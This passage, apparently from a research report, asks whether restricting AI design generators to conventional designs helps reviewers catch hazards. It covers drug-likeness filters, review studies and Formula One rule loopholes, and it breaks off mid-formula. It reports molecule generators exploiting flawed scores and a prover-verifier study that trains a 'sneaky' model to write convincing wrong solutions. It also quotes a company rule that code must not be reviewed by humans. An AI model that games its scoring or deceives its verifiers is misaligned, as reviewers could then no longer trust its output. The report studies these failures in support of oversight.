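*SG1002 and Catenated Divalent Organic Sulfur Compounds as Promising Hydrogen Sulfide Prodrugs* notes that the rule concerns passive absorption and doesn't apply to peptides, natural products or molecules that the body actively carries into cells. The rule also doesn't test whether a molecule treats a disease or poisons the patient.

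Drug developers got much better at avoiding absorption problems in the 1990s. According to *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines*, poor availability in the body and related problems caused 39% of failures in clinical studies in 1991 and 8% in 2000. The rule probably explains little of this drop, because chemists had designed most of the drugs in trials in 2000 before the rule came out.

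### Scoring one molecule

The rule of five accepts 499 daltons and counts 501 as a violation. The quantitative estimate of drug-likeness (QED), which Bickerton and colleagues proposed later, uses sliding scales instead. It covers eight properties, which are the rule's four plus polar surface area, rotatable bonds, aromatic rings and structural alerts (patterns of atoms that have caused trouble before). As *QEX* explains, a smooth curve for each property follows how common each value is in a reference set, which for the original QED was approved oral drugs. The curve turns the property into a desirability d between 0 and 1. With a weight w for each property, the score is a weighted geometric mean:

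QED = exp[(w₁ ln d₁ + … + w₈ ln d₈) / (w₁ + … + w₈)]

The table takes an invented molecule through both tests, with invented desirabilities.

| Property | Value | Rule-of-five limit | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 520 daltons | 500 | 0.4 |
| Calculated logP | 4.2 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Hydrogen-bond donors | 2 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Hydrogen-bond acceptors | 7 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Polar surface area | 95 square ångströms | – | 0.7 |
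| Rotatable bonds | 8 | – | 0.5 |
| Aromatic rings | 3 | – | 0.8 |
| Structural alerts | 1 | – | 0.5 |

The molecule breaks one limit, so it passes the rule of five. With equal weights, its QED is the eighth root of the product of the desirabilities, which is 0.62. A molecule can also have a high QED despite one bad property if the others are nearly ideal. For example, a molecule with seven desirabilities of 0.95 and one of 0.2 scores 0.78.

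QED is a poor goal for a generator because there is little room to improve it. In *DOCKSTRING*, two search methods could not raise it above 0.948, a score that molecules already in the dataset seemed to reach. The paper recommends using QED as a soft constraint instead.

### Alerts and synthesis scores

Some structural alerts mark chemical groups that react indiscriminately with proteins. Others mark groups that interfere with laboratory tests and make an inactive molecule look active. *HEDGEHOG* (Ryabchenko, Gurevich and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for molecule generators, collects 2,458 alerts from 23 sets of rules. It points out that established drugs contain some of them and that no collection works as a universal ban. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (Liu and Liu, 2026) likewise advises chemists to consider the kind of molecule and the laboratory test when judging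 an alert.

Chemists also have to be able to make the molecule. The most common measure of this is the synthetic accessibility (SA) score, which runs from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard). It favours fragments that are common in known molecules and penalises features such as awkward ring systems, so it comes close to measuring how conventional a molecule looks. A slower method is retrosynthesis, in which a program works backwards from the molecule, through known reactions, to chemicals that are for sale.

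Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, checked the quick scores against a retrosynthesis program. Given one molecule for which the program found a route and one for which it didn't, the SA score ranks the pair correctly 87% of the time. Another score, SCScore, is right 61% of the time, which is worse than counting the characters in the molecule's written formula (69%). No such score can be perfect, because moving one group of atoms can require a completely different route.

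### Filters, rewards and known reactions

A generator that only imitates known molecules already produces fairly conventional ones. In *Data-driven design and screening of novel Klebsiella pneumoniae carbapenemase-2 β-lactamase inhibitors*, 71% of a generator's molecules met the rule of five and only 3% contained patterns from a well-known set of alerts. Gao and Coley similarly found that such generators produce about the same proportion of synthesizable molecules as their training data contain.

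Generated molecules tend to be harder to make when the generator optimises a score. Gao and Coley ran three generators on design goals scored from 0 to 1 and examined the 100 best molecules for each. On the harder goals, the retrosynthesis program found routes for only 30.2% of them. Training on a collection with far more makeable molecules raised the share only to 32.7%. A safeguard that relies only on the choice of training data may therefore weaken once a generator optimises for performance.

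Filtering the finished molecules didn't always help either, because for several goals few or none of the top 100 could be synthesized. Multiplying the goal's score by a rescaled SA score worked much better, raising the synthesizable share on the harder goals from 30.2% to 80.2%, while using SCScore raised it to 55.4%. But the best score fell by more than 0.2 on some goals.

Not all of that should count as a loss from the restriction, because the top unrestricted molecule's score is worth nothing if nobody can make the molecule. Gao and Coley therefore also compared the best makeable molecule from each search, and in some cases the restricted search found a better one. They suggest searching without the restriction first, filtering out molecules that can't be made, and adding the SA score only if the remaining molecules are clearly worse than those removed.

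A generator can also build every molecule from purchasable chemicals using known reactions. *Barking up the right tree* (2020) tested this approach on ten goals. Two unrestricted generators usually reached the highest scores, but the restricted one still found high-scoring molecules and was consistently good on synthesis. *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026) favours such methods because synthesis scores can be unreliable for unfamiliar molecules and often don't reflect the cost of a synthesis or whether the necessary reactions are available.

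Tighter limits can even help the search. In *Scalable and Cost-Efficient de Novo Template-Based Molecular Generation* (2025), steering a template-based generator towards cheaper syntheses lowered costs and raised the average score. It also made the generator rely on fewer ingredients and produce less varied molecules, until the researchers added a penalty for over-exploitation.

Chemists can also leave the generator unchanged and correct its output. *A Genetic Algorithm for Navigating Synthesizable Molecular Spaces* (2025) describes a program that takes molecules from unrestricted generators and looks for similar ones that chemists can make. It scores the five best candidates for each molecule and keeps the top one.

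### High scores for useless molecules

Penalties often fail to exclude some kinds of unrealistic molecules. *Deep learning for molecular design* (2019) describes a generator that returned many molecules with unrealistically large carbon rings despite a penalty based on the synthetic accessibility (SA) score. Other researchers then added more penalty terms.

Docking scores are especially easy to exploit. A docking program estimates how tightly a molecule fits into a protein, and Liu and Liu note that adding atoms can inflate the result. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a generator that optimised only docking scores and produced greasy molecules of a kind that dissolves poorly and sticks to many proteins at once. The best molecules from three other generators had a QED of only about 0.22 to 0.32. One of the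 three, RGFN, builds molecules only through known reactions. Its molecules were presumably makeable, but restricting how a generator builds molecules doesn't correct a flawed scoring method, and they were still useless as drugs.

Philipp Renz and colleagues collected failures like these in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of their work, describes a deliberately silly generator that copies a known molecule and inserts one carbon atom. This generator got a perfect score for novelty and did almost as well as serious generators, or better, on the other standard measures.

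In their main experiment, Renz and colleagues used three classifiers that each predicted whether a molecule would act on a certain protein. The generators optimised the first classifier's prediction, which kept rising while the other two predictions lagged behind. The prediction from the classifier trained on different data sometimes fell. The researchers concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the first classifier.

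Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the result but attributed it to the classifiers, whose scores already differed on ordinary molecules. For one protein, real molecules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the first classifier scored below 0.2 on the classifier trained on different data. The datasets were also tiny, with as few as 40 active molecules. The problem did not appear when Langevin and colleagues used classifiers whose scores agreed better from the start.

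This is a good objection to the experiment, but Langevin and colleagues still accept that the generators tended to return molecules that were unstable or impossible to make. The high-scoring molecules had features that a medicinal chemist would reject, such as reactive groups, nitrogen-fluorine bonds, and long chains of atoms other than carbon.

### What the filters throw away

Ryabchenko and colleagues tested 22 generators on KRAS G12D, a mutant protein that drives many cancers. Each generator had 1,000 attempts per run, and the molecules were then filtered for properties, structural alerts, synthesis, docking and fit in three dimensions. The best generator averaged 127 molecules that passed every filter, and two generators had none. None of the six standard measures that the researchers checked, such as novelty, was significantly associated with passing the filters.

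All 2,335 molecules that passed the filters differed from the known KRAS inhibitors. Their average similarity to the nearest known inhibitor, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.195, compared with 0.189 before most of the filtering. One generator, which the researchers had trained on known inhibitors, produced near-copies of them, but none passed the filters.

Running real molecules through the same filters helps explain why. The table shows how many remained after each stage at the default settings.

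| Stage | 673 approved oral drugs | 629 known KRAS inhibitors |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | 72% | 45% |
| Structural alerts | 55% | 43% |
| Synthesis | 44% | 0.3% |

The synthesis stage was stricter for the inhibitors, because they also had to pass a retrosynthesis search that the researchers skipped for the approved drugs. At the default settings, the search alone found routes for only eight of the 629 inhibitors. With more time and longer routes allowed, it found routes for 230. Many of the failed searches had stopped at simple chemicals that were missing from the program's list of ingredients. Chemists have presumably made these known inhibitors, so most of the rejections were mistakes.

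A company with a million candidates can tolerate such mistakes, because it needs only a few good molecules and has to narrow the list somehow. But if the same filters had been binding rules, they would have kept more than half of these approved drugs off the market.

### Approved drugs that break the rules

The rule of five is less strict than the benchmark's filters, but it would still have excluded many approved drugs if chemists had applied it strictly. Pirie, Stanway-Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *An analysis of the physicochemical properties of oral drugs*, examined 371 oral drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2000 to 2022. Of these, 17% broke two or more of the rule's limits. The share was 12% in the 2000s, 20% in the 2010s and 18% from 2020 to 2022.

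Some of the limits now fit drugs less well than others. In the same set, 27% of the drugs weighed more than 500 daltons and 20% had a calculated logP above 5, but only 1% had more than five hydrogen-bond donors. Applying Lipinski's method to these drugs would raise the weight limit to 589 daltons and tighten the donor limit.

*Two Decades under the Influence of the Rule of Five* (Shultz, 2019) had already compared drugs approved before and after the original analysis. The cut-offs for molecular weight and hydrogen-bond acceptors had risen substantially, while those for greasiness and hydrogen-bond donors had stayed about the same. Shultz therefore argues that molecular weight is not a drug-like property, and doubts that any such properties exist. Pirie and colleagues still recommend keeping molecules small where possible, but oppose using the limits as rigid constraints.

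A count of approved drugs can't settle this dispute. It leaves out the molecules that failed, so it doesn't show whether a heavy molecule is less likely to succeed than a light one. Pirie and colleagues acknowledge that no suitable comparison set of non-drugs exists. Chemists have also been following the rule for decades, which is part of why so many drugs meet it.

Natural products are a weak example of what the rule would exclude. *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* reports that 14% of the oral drugs among the world's essential medicines broke two or more limits. Drugs of natural origin broke the limits about as often as the others, although the researchers had expected most of the 14% to be natural products.

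Macrocycles, which have a ring of 12 or more atoms, are a much clearer case. Nine of the ten in Pirie and colleagues' set failed the rule, and their average weight was 795 daltons. The ring holds the molecule in shape, which probably helps it cross membranes despite its size. In July 2026, the FDA (2026) announced that it had approved enlicitide, the first pill that lowers cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Its maker, Merck (2026), describes it as a macrocyclic peptide and reports that it cut "bad" cholesterol by 56% and 59% more than a placebo in two trials.

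The rule would also have discouraged protein degraders. One end of a degrader holds the harmful protein, and the other end holds part of the cell's disposal machinery, which then destroys the protein. A molecule with two working ends is bound to be heavy. *Veppanu launch brings new option for advanced breast cancer* (Pinching, 2026) reports that vepdegestrant, the first approved drug of the main type of degrader, went on sale in the United States in August 2026 as a treatment taken by mouth once a day.

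### AI-designed drugs in trials

According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), the FDA had not fully approved any AI-designed drug by October 2026. The most advanced candidate is rentosertib, a small molecule for a lung-scarring disease. Few generated molecules get nearly this far. *A Systematic Evaluation of Molecule Generation Models for De Novo Drug Design* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 82 generation methods and compiles eight representative cases in which researchers had made and tested the molecules.

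Trial results offer indirect evidence that AI-designed drugs are conventional. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80–90% succeeded in Phase I, which mainly tests safety and how the body handles a drug. The paper suggests that AI is therefore good at finding molecules with drug-like properties. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the underlying counts as 21 of 24 in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. The Phase II success rate is about average for the industry.

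We would expect this pattern if the molecules behaved well in the body but were no better than usual at treating disease. But the numbers are far too small to be sure. With 24 drugs, the true success rate in Phase I could easily be 70%. The analysis also included vaccines, biological drugs and old drugs with new uses, so it didn't test only generated molecules.

*AI-Designed Molecules in Drug Discovery, Structural Novelty Evaluation, and Implications* (2025) reviewed 71 published cases of AI-designed molecules that worked in tests. When the AI system had learned from known active molecules, 58.1% of cases had a similarity above 0.4 to a known compound, the review's cutoff for low novelty. When the system worked from the shape of the protein, only 17.9% did. A generator's training data can therefore keep its designs close to existing drugs even when no rule requires it.

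Human chemists also stay close to marketed drugs. In *Rings in Clinical Trials and Drugs*, Shearer, Castro and colleagues (2022) found that 67% of small molecules in trials contain only ring systems that marketed drugs already use. Molecules in trials use 0.1% of the approximately 450,000 available ring systems.

### Familiar molecules with unknown effects

Generated molecules are easier to review when they resemble known drugs. Programs that predict toxicity or absorption are more reliable for molecules similar to those they were trained on, and a chemist who sees a familiar group of atoms may remember what went wrong with it before. A structural alert can point to the exact atoms that might cause harm. Retrosynthesis makes a molecule's manufacture properly inspectable, because a chemist can check every step.

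None of these rules lets a reviewer trace what the molecule will do in the body, so they can show that a design is conventional but not that it is inspectable. Thalidomide weighs 258 daltons and meets all four of Lipinski's limits, yet it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. Researchers didn't identify the protein responsible, cereblon, until 2010.

A strict filter would discard vepdegestrant because it is a large molecule, yet a chemist can explain what each end does. One end binds the oestrogen receptor that drives the cancer it targets. The other binds cereblon, a protein researchers could use once they understood how thalidomide affects it.

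## Whether reviewers find more faults in restricted designs

Most restrictions on design generators are worthwhile only if reviewers catch more faults in the designs that are still allowed. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by hiding the same hazards in restricted and unrestricted designs and counting how many reviewers find. Researchers have tested parts of the claim, including whether people notice a simple model's mistakes and whether training an AI system to write clearly helps people check its work.

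### Simple models and their mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some saw the model's workings, such as the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight. All versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

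People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they relied on their model no more than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden workings relied on theirs. On average, everyone would have done better by copying their model's predictions.

The researchers also tested whether people would correct a serious mistake. The model did not account for the balance between bathrooms and bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The published test statistics imply a small to moderate gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second and fourth. There was no gap in the third experiment, where people had written down their own estimates before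 they saw the model.

The most likely explanation is that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a warning that the combination of rooms was unusual. Their estimates improved, and those who could see the workings no longer did worse than those who could not.

This is good evidence that making a system readable doesn't automatically help its users catch its mistakes. It is weaker evidence about design review, because the participants were laypeople pricing one apartment at a time, while a reviewer studies the system itself. The researchers did study the system, and once they saw how heavily it weighted bathrooms, they could invent apartments it would misprice. The readable model therefore helped people who were looking for a weakness and slightly hindered people who only wanted a price. Reviewers might get the benefit without the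 drawback if they wrote down what they expected before opening a design, and if software flagged its unusual features.

### Coupled problems

Experiments on coupling give some support to modular designs. In *Cognition and Complexity* (2002), Hirschi and Frey asked people to adjust the inputs of a computer model until its outputs reached their targets. When each input affected only one output, the time people needed rose roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. When the inputs affected each other's outputs, the time rose much more steeply. Kaushik Sinha and Olivier de Weck had people assemble ball-and-stick models of molecules. Assembly time rose more than proportionally with a model's structural complexity, a measure that combines its parts, its connections and their arrangement.

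Both results fit the idea that a reviewer's work depends on how many pairs of parts interact. But people who adjust or assemble something know what they are aiming for and can tell when they have reached it. A reviewer looking for an unknown hazard can't tell when the search is complete, and might spend less time on a simple design because it seems safe.

### Choosing between AI-designed drones

People also judge unconventional designs differently once they can see them. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students, 29 of them drone hobbyists and the rest taking an engineering course, to pick the best of 2, 8 or 16 AI-generated drones for jobs such as monitoring wildfires. The students judged each set from 3D renderings, from performance figures with charts, and from both together. The correct choice was the drone that a standard ranking method put first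 for hover time, lift and cost, based on simulator results.

Students chose best when they saw only the numbers. Among the engineering students, adding the renderings lowered accuracy by 0.63 standard deviations when there were two drones to choose from and by 0.30 when there were 8 or 16. In the two-drone problem, 155 of the 156 students picked the better drone from the numbers, but 55 of them switched to the more conventional one when they also saw the renderings.

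Xu and colleagues suggest that renderings may bias engineers against unusual designs, but they accept that the students may have noticed real problems that the simulator left out. One student wrote of the drone with the best figures, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". Such doubts are sometimes right. When an engineer ran a more detailed simulation of a pilot version of GPT-6 Astra's stent, some of its crown tips touched, which the simpler simulation had missed.

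The experiment measured how often students agreed with a simulator, so it doesn't show whether they could find faults. It does suggest that restricting a generator to conventional designs could sacrifice less performance in practice than in theory. If a third of reviewers would reject the better design because it looks strange, a company with an unrestricted generator would still lose some of the performance gain.

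### Training AI systems to write checkable solutions

The clearest evidence that restricting an AI system's output can help people find errors comes from school mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to solve grade-school problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

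The researchers then tried a training method with two models, a large "prover" that writes solutions and a much smaller "verifier" that judges them. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to convince the verifier in two roles. In its helpful role it earns rewards for convincing solutions that are correct, and in its sneaky role for convincing solutions that are wrong.

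The sneaky solutions then become training examples for the next verifier, so old tricks stop working. The method aims for two properties, which real training only approximates. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted.

By the end of training, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the untrained model. The prover had also improved half as much at mathematics as the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the other model. The helpful prover therefore gave 25% fewer correct answers and twice as many wrong ones.

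This improved human checking, but on easy problems with a strict time limit. The training also needs problems with known answers, which exist for school mathematics but not for most questions about whether a machine is safe. Verifiers with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked, but a verifier ten times smaller, or one as large as the prover, led to solutions that were hard to follow.

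The method also teaches the model to deceive. Over the rounds, contractors got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although the researchers warn that this part of the human testing had design flaws. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts, so a company that used the helpful one would also have trained it to write convincing wrong solutions.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer, and the translator rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained by their version of the older method. They used small models from 2023 and 2024, and say that the older method may have done badly partly because they gave the model no room to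 reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

Even if people did, the approach might not carry over to physical designs. A valid proof shows that an answer is right, however the solver found it, but a clear explanation of a tangled circuit doesn't make the circuit itself any less tangled. The translator would have to produce a tidier circuit with the same function, and that circuit might be larger or slower.

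Few studies in this field test human checkers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that researchers mostly use verification to train models or assume that the checker makes no mistakes. But people can misjudge even a check that someone has laid out for them.

### When output grows faster than review

A clearer design helps only if someone has time to review it. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers and 196,212 proposed code changes. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting about twice as many changes as before, and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer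 doubled.

| Share of code changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of changes that no person commented on quadrupled. Reviewers wrote about as many reviews with comments each month as before, but approved twice as many changes without comment. A coding rule that halved the time needed for each review would only have let these reviewers keep up with their growing workload.

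The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, as did the rate of later fixes. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs, which users tend to notice, but it provides little evidence about dangerous behaviour that nothing has triggered yet.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem. This shift could help reviewers find hazards that nobody specified, because a reviewer who thinks about what code is for may also ask what else it could do. But interviewees also described fatigue and shallow or skipped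 reviews, and developers who used AI for review were no less likely to have trouble keeping up.

Some companies have gone further. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

### AI reviewers

If AI systems do the reviewing, we need to know whether they find more faults in restricted designs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a popular Python framework for building websites. Every change had passed its original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong after running stricter tests and checking each label. The models could read the code, run it and write their own tests. The table shows how many of the wrong changes the models accepted at two settings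 that control how much work the model does.

| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct changes. Suppose one change in six is wrong, as is roughly the case for Django changes that pass the original tests. If Opus at high effort reviewed them with that average rate of false alarms, about one in eleven accepted changes would still be wrong. That improvement is worthwhile for a review that costs around ten cents, but the review would be a poor final check on anything dangerous.

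Some of the missed faults are debatable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not have required what the failing test checked. A reviewer who accepted one of these changes may have had a reasonable view of what the software was supposed to do. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product relies on AI reviewers, so they had little reason to make the reviewers look bad.

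The code was very conventional, written in a readable language and a framework familiar to the models. The reviewers still missed some faults. But the study didn't give them tangled versions of the same changes, so it doesn't show how much the readability helped. When the reviewers rejected a wrong change, they usually named the actual defect, which a person could then confirm much faster than by searching the code for it.

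A second AI system's agreement can also be misleading. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had GPT-5.5 defend its answers to 513 very hard exam questions while Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned it. After the questioning, the high-confidence answers were right 59% of the time, compared with 31% for the rest. On the 25 engineering questions, however, the high-confidence answers were right less often than the others (31% compared with 56%). With so few questions this could easily be chance, but a company should test such a system on engineering before using it on engineering designs.

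### Reading a chip without labels

AI help could also reduce the need for restrictions by making opaque designs readable. In August 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published the layout of a small chip and challenged readers to work out what it did. *Can you reverse engineer an ASIC?* showed all the metal and transistors and gave sample inputs and outputs, but included no circuit diagram or names for the internal signals.

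Jane Street's *Results from the ASIC puzzle* reports about 400 submissions from more than 30 countries, some from high school students. The chip turned out to check solutions to Star Battle, a puzzle in which the player places two stars in every row, column and region of a grid so that no two stars touch. Solvers first recovered the logic gates from the layout, then simulated the circuit and worked out the purpose of each part. Most combined free chip-design software with their own tools, many of them written by AI systems.

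The puzzle wasn't a clean test of whether AI systems can read a chip. Jane Street asked solvers to use AI only for writing code and not to give it the puzzle files. It also left the names of the standard cells in the files and laid them out to hint at the circuit's purpose.

The analysis relied heavily on those standard cells, which came from an open-source library that publishes each cell's function. This let a program turn the chip's layout into logic gates. The same tools would have failed on Thompson's evolved circuit, because its behaviour depended on effects that a model of on-off switches leaves out. AI help therefore seems to work best on designs that already follow some conventions. It might let regulators drop rules about labels and documentation, which software can partly reconstruct, while keeping the rules about clocks and standard parts that make the reconstruction possible.

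The reviewer then has to trust the tools. One solver, Alejandro Soto Franco, built a model of the chip that reproduced the sample outputs perfectly, even though it had the wrong value for every cell that should supply a constant 1. The error disabled the check for touching stars, so the model would have accepted invalid solutions. Soto Franco found the error by running a separate simulator on new inputs and comparing the results. A safety reviewer with only the first model could have confidently reached a wrong conclusion about what the chip allowed.

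Comparing independent tools is a good defence, and AI systems make it easier to build a second one. The comparison works less well if the same AI system writes both and makes the same mistake twice. It also covers only the inputs that somebody thinks to try.

Jane Street had also hidden a few joke responses in the chip, which appeared for certain wrong solutions. Solvers could finish the puzzle without finding them all, because the chip signalled success as soon as they entered the right grid. A reviewer could miss a dangerous function in the same way, and would have no signal that the search for hazards was complete.

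### The missing experiment

All the measured results on checking concern faults in function, such as a wrong price, a wrong answer or code that fails a test. No experimenter planted a hazard outside the specification and asked reviewers to find it. The apartment with three bathrooms came closest, because most participants had no warning to watch for odd combinations of rooms, but the fault was still a wrong output.

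A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Engineers could have a generator produce two brake controllers for the same requirements, one restricted to inspectable designs and one unrestricted. They could hide the same hazard in both, such as a counter that releases the brakes when it overflows after 400 days. Each reviewer would get one controller, a fixed time limit and a general instruction to report anything dangerous.

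If 30% of reviewers found the hazard in the unrestricted controller and 45% found it in the restricted one, an experiment with about 160 reviewers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Xu and colleagues recruited 156 students for their drone study, so recruiting enough reviewers is feasible, although experienced engineers would cost far more than students.

The researchers would also have to count false alarms, since reviewers who distrust anything unfamiliar could find many hazards by objecting to everything. They would also need to repeat the test with AI assistance, which many reviewers now have. If assisted reviewers found the counter equally often in both controllers, the restriction would no longer help them find that kind of hazard, and that benefit could hardly justify a slower or larger controller.

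## How competitors exploit written design rules

A restriction on designs does little good if a generator can meet its wording while defeating its purpose. Such a design exploits a loophole. Formula One has an unusually long public record of loopholes because its teams pay large numbers of engineers to make cars faster within a detailed rulebook, and rivals protest when a team succeeds. The main cases involve a part with a second function, a gap in a definition, or a limit that inspectors check only under test conditions.

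### A fan that also cooled the engine

In 1978 Gordon Murray, who designed the Brabham team's cars, needed more downforce, which presses a car onto the road and lets it corner faster. Lotus got it from shaped tunnels under its car, but Brabham's engine was too wide to leave room for them. A fan could also create downforce by sucking air out from under the car, as one had done on an American sports car in 1970.

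Article 3.7 of the rules seemed to forbid this, because it required any part whose "primary function" was aerodynamic to stay fixed relative to the body of the car. The sport had restricted movable wings in 1969 after several tall ones collapsed. According to Revs Institute's *The Gordon Murray Automotive T.50*, a lawyer told Murray that a part's primary function is the one that accounts for more than half of its influence. Brabham therefore laid a radiator flat on top of the engine, sealed the engine bay and the underside with flexible skirts, and put a large fan at the back. The fan pulled air through the radiator and from beneath the car.

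Motor Sport's 1978 report *The Brabham-Alfa Romeo fan* gives Murray's estimate that the fan was 70% for cooling and 30% for downforce, and adds that inspectors more or less agreed. The Revs Institute's article reports that 55% of the air went through the radiator. Either figure passes a 50% test, but measuring the airflow could not show why the fan was there. Murray later told Cooper, for *Vacuum clean-up*, that the idea had started from the question of how to get more downforce.

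The gain was probably enormous. Murray recalled that the suction exceeded the car's weight even at a standstill, and thought the car would have lapped Monaco 10 seconds faster than a conventional one. He was proud of the car and speaking twenty years later, and nobody timed it at full speed in public. But Brabham had its drivers qualify with full fuel tanks to hide their pace, and they still started second and third, and one of them, Niki Lauda, won the race.

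The CSI, then the governing body, had accepted Murray's description without seeing the car, and the race stewards rejected protests from five teams. The teams' association then proposed letting the car race until 1 August. A CSI commission split two to two, and its chairman voted against the proposal. The CSI banned cars with fans from 23 June on safety grounds, but let the win stand. Murray later told Auto123 that the car was never banned and that it stopped racing because of pressure from other teams. Motor Sport's account is more convincing on this point because it dates from that summer and describes the vote.

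The CSI named the device in its ban, which avoided any further argument about functions. The ban was easy to enforce, but as Motor Sport describes it, a fan that only cooled the engine would have been illegal too. The CSI also had reason to hurry, because Lotus built a mock-up of its own car with two fans on the Monday after the race. Murray came to agree that the ban was right, because rivals would have rushed out very dangerous copies.

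### A gap that didn't count as a hole

Formula One rewrote its rules for 2009 to reduce downforce and make overtaking easier. One target was the diffuser, an upward-sloping channel under the back of the car that lowers the air pressure beneath it. The rules limited the diffuser's height to 175 mm, but the limit applied only to bodywork visible from below. They also required the surfaces under the car to be solid, with no holes that exposed the parts above.

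Brawn, Toyota and Williams put a second channel above the first, where it couldn't be seen from below. The floor of a Formula One car has two levels, and the teams fed air into the upper channel through openings at the step between the levels. Rivals said these openings were forbidden holes. The three teams replied, in essence, that a gap between two surfaces isn't a hole in either one.

Autosport's *FIA declares double diffusers legal* reports that the court of appeal of the FIA, which now governs the sport, rejected the appeals of Ferrari, Red Bull and Renault. Sky Sports' *Trio cleared over diffusers* notes that Jenson Button had by then won the first two races for Brawn. A commonly quoted estimate of the gain from the double diffuser is about half a second a lap. Brawn won both championships that year, although its car had other strengths too.

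BMW's motorsport director, Mario Theissen, accepted the ruling, but in F1Technical's *We will accept the decision* he points out that it failed to deliver the intended cut in downforce and that several teams would have to spend heavily on changing their cars. Once a court allows a loophole, competitors have little choice but to copy it. The sport banned double diffusers from 2011, after they had been used for two full seasons.

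### An engine measured cold

An engine's compression ratio is the volume of a cylinder when the piston is at the bottom of its stroke, divided by the volume when it is at the top. A higher ratio gets more work out of the same fuel. For 2026 the FIA lowered the limit from 18:1 to 16:1. Autosport's *FIA's engine compromise* says the change was meant to attract new manufacturers and suit sustainable fuels. Article C5.4.3 of the rules provided for measuring the ratio at ambient temperature.

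Mercedes found a way to keep its engine's compression ratio within the 16:1 limit when cold and exceed it when hot, according to Autosport. Heat normally lowers the ratio slightly. The method may depend on how the piston and connecting rod expand, and a small expansion would be enough. Each cylinder of a 1.6-litre V6 sweeps about 267 cubic centimetres, so at 16:1 the space left above the piston is 17.8 cubic centimetres. To reach 17:1, a piston 80 mm wide has to rise only 0.22 mm further.

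Rivals put the gain at up to 13 horsepower, or 0.3 to 0.4 seconds a lap, reports Noble, in *F1 moves to ban engine tricks and brings new test forward*. Toto Wolff, who runs the Mercedes team, said it was a couple of horsepower at best. A textbook formula for an ideal engine with compression ratio r helps to compare these claims:

efficiency = 1 − r^(−0.4)

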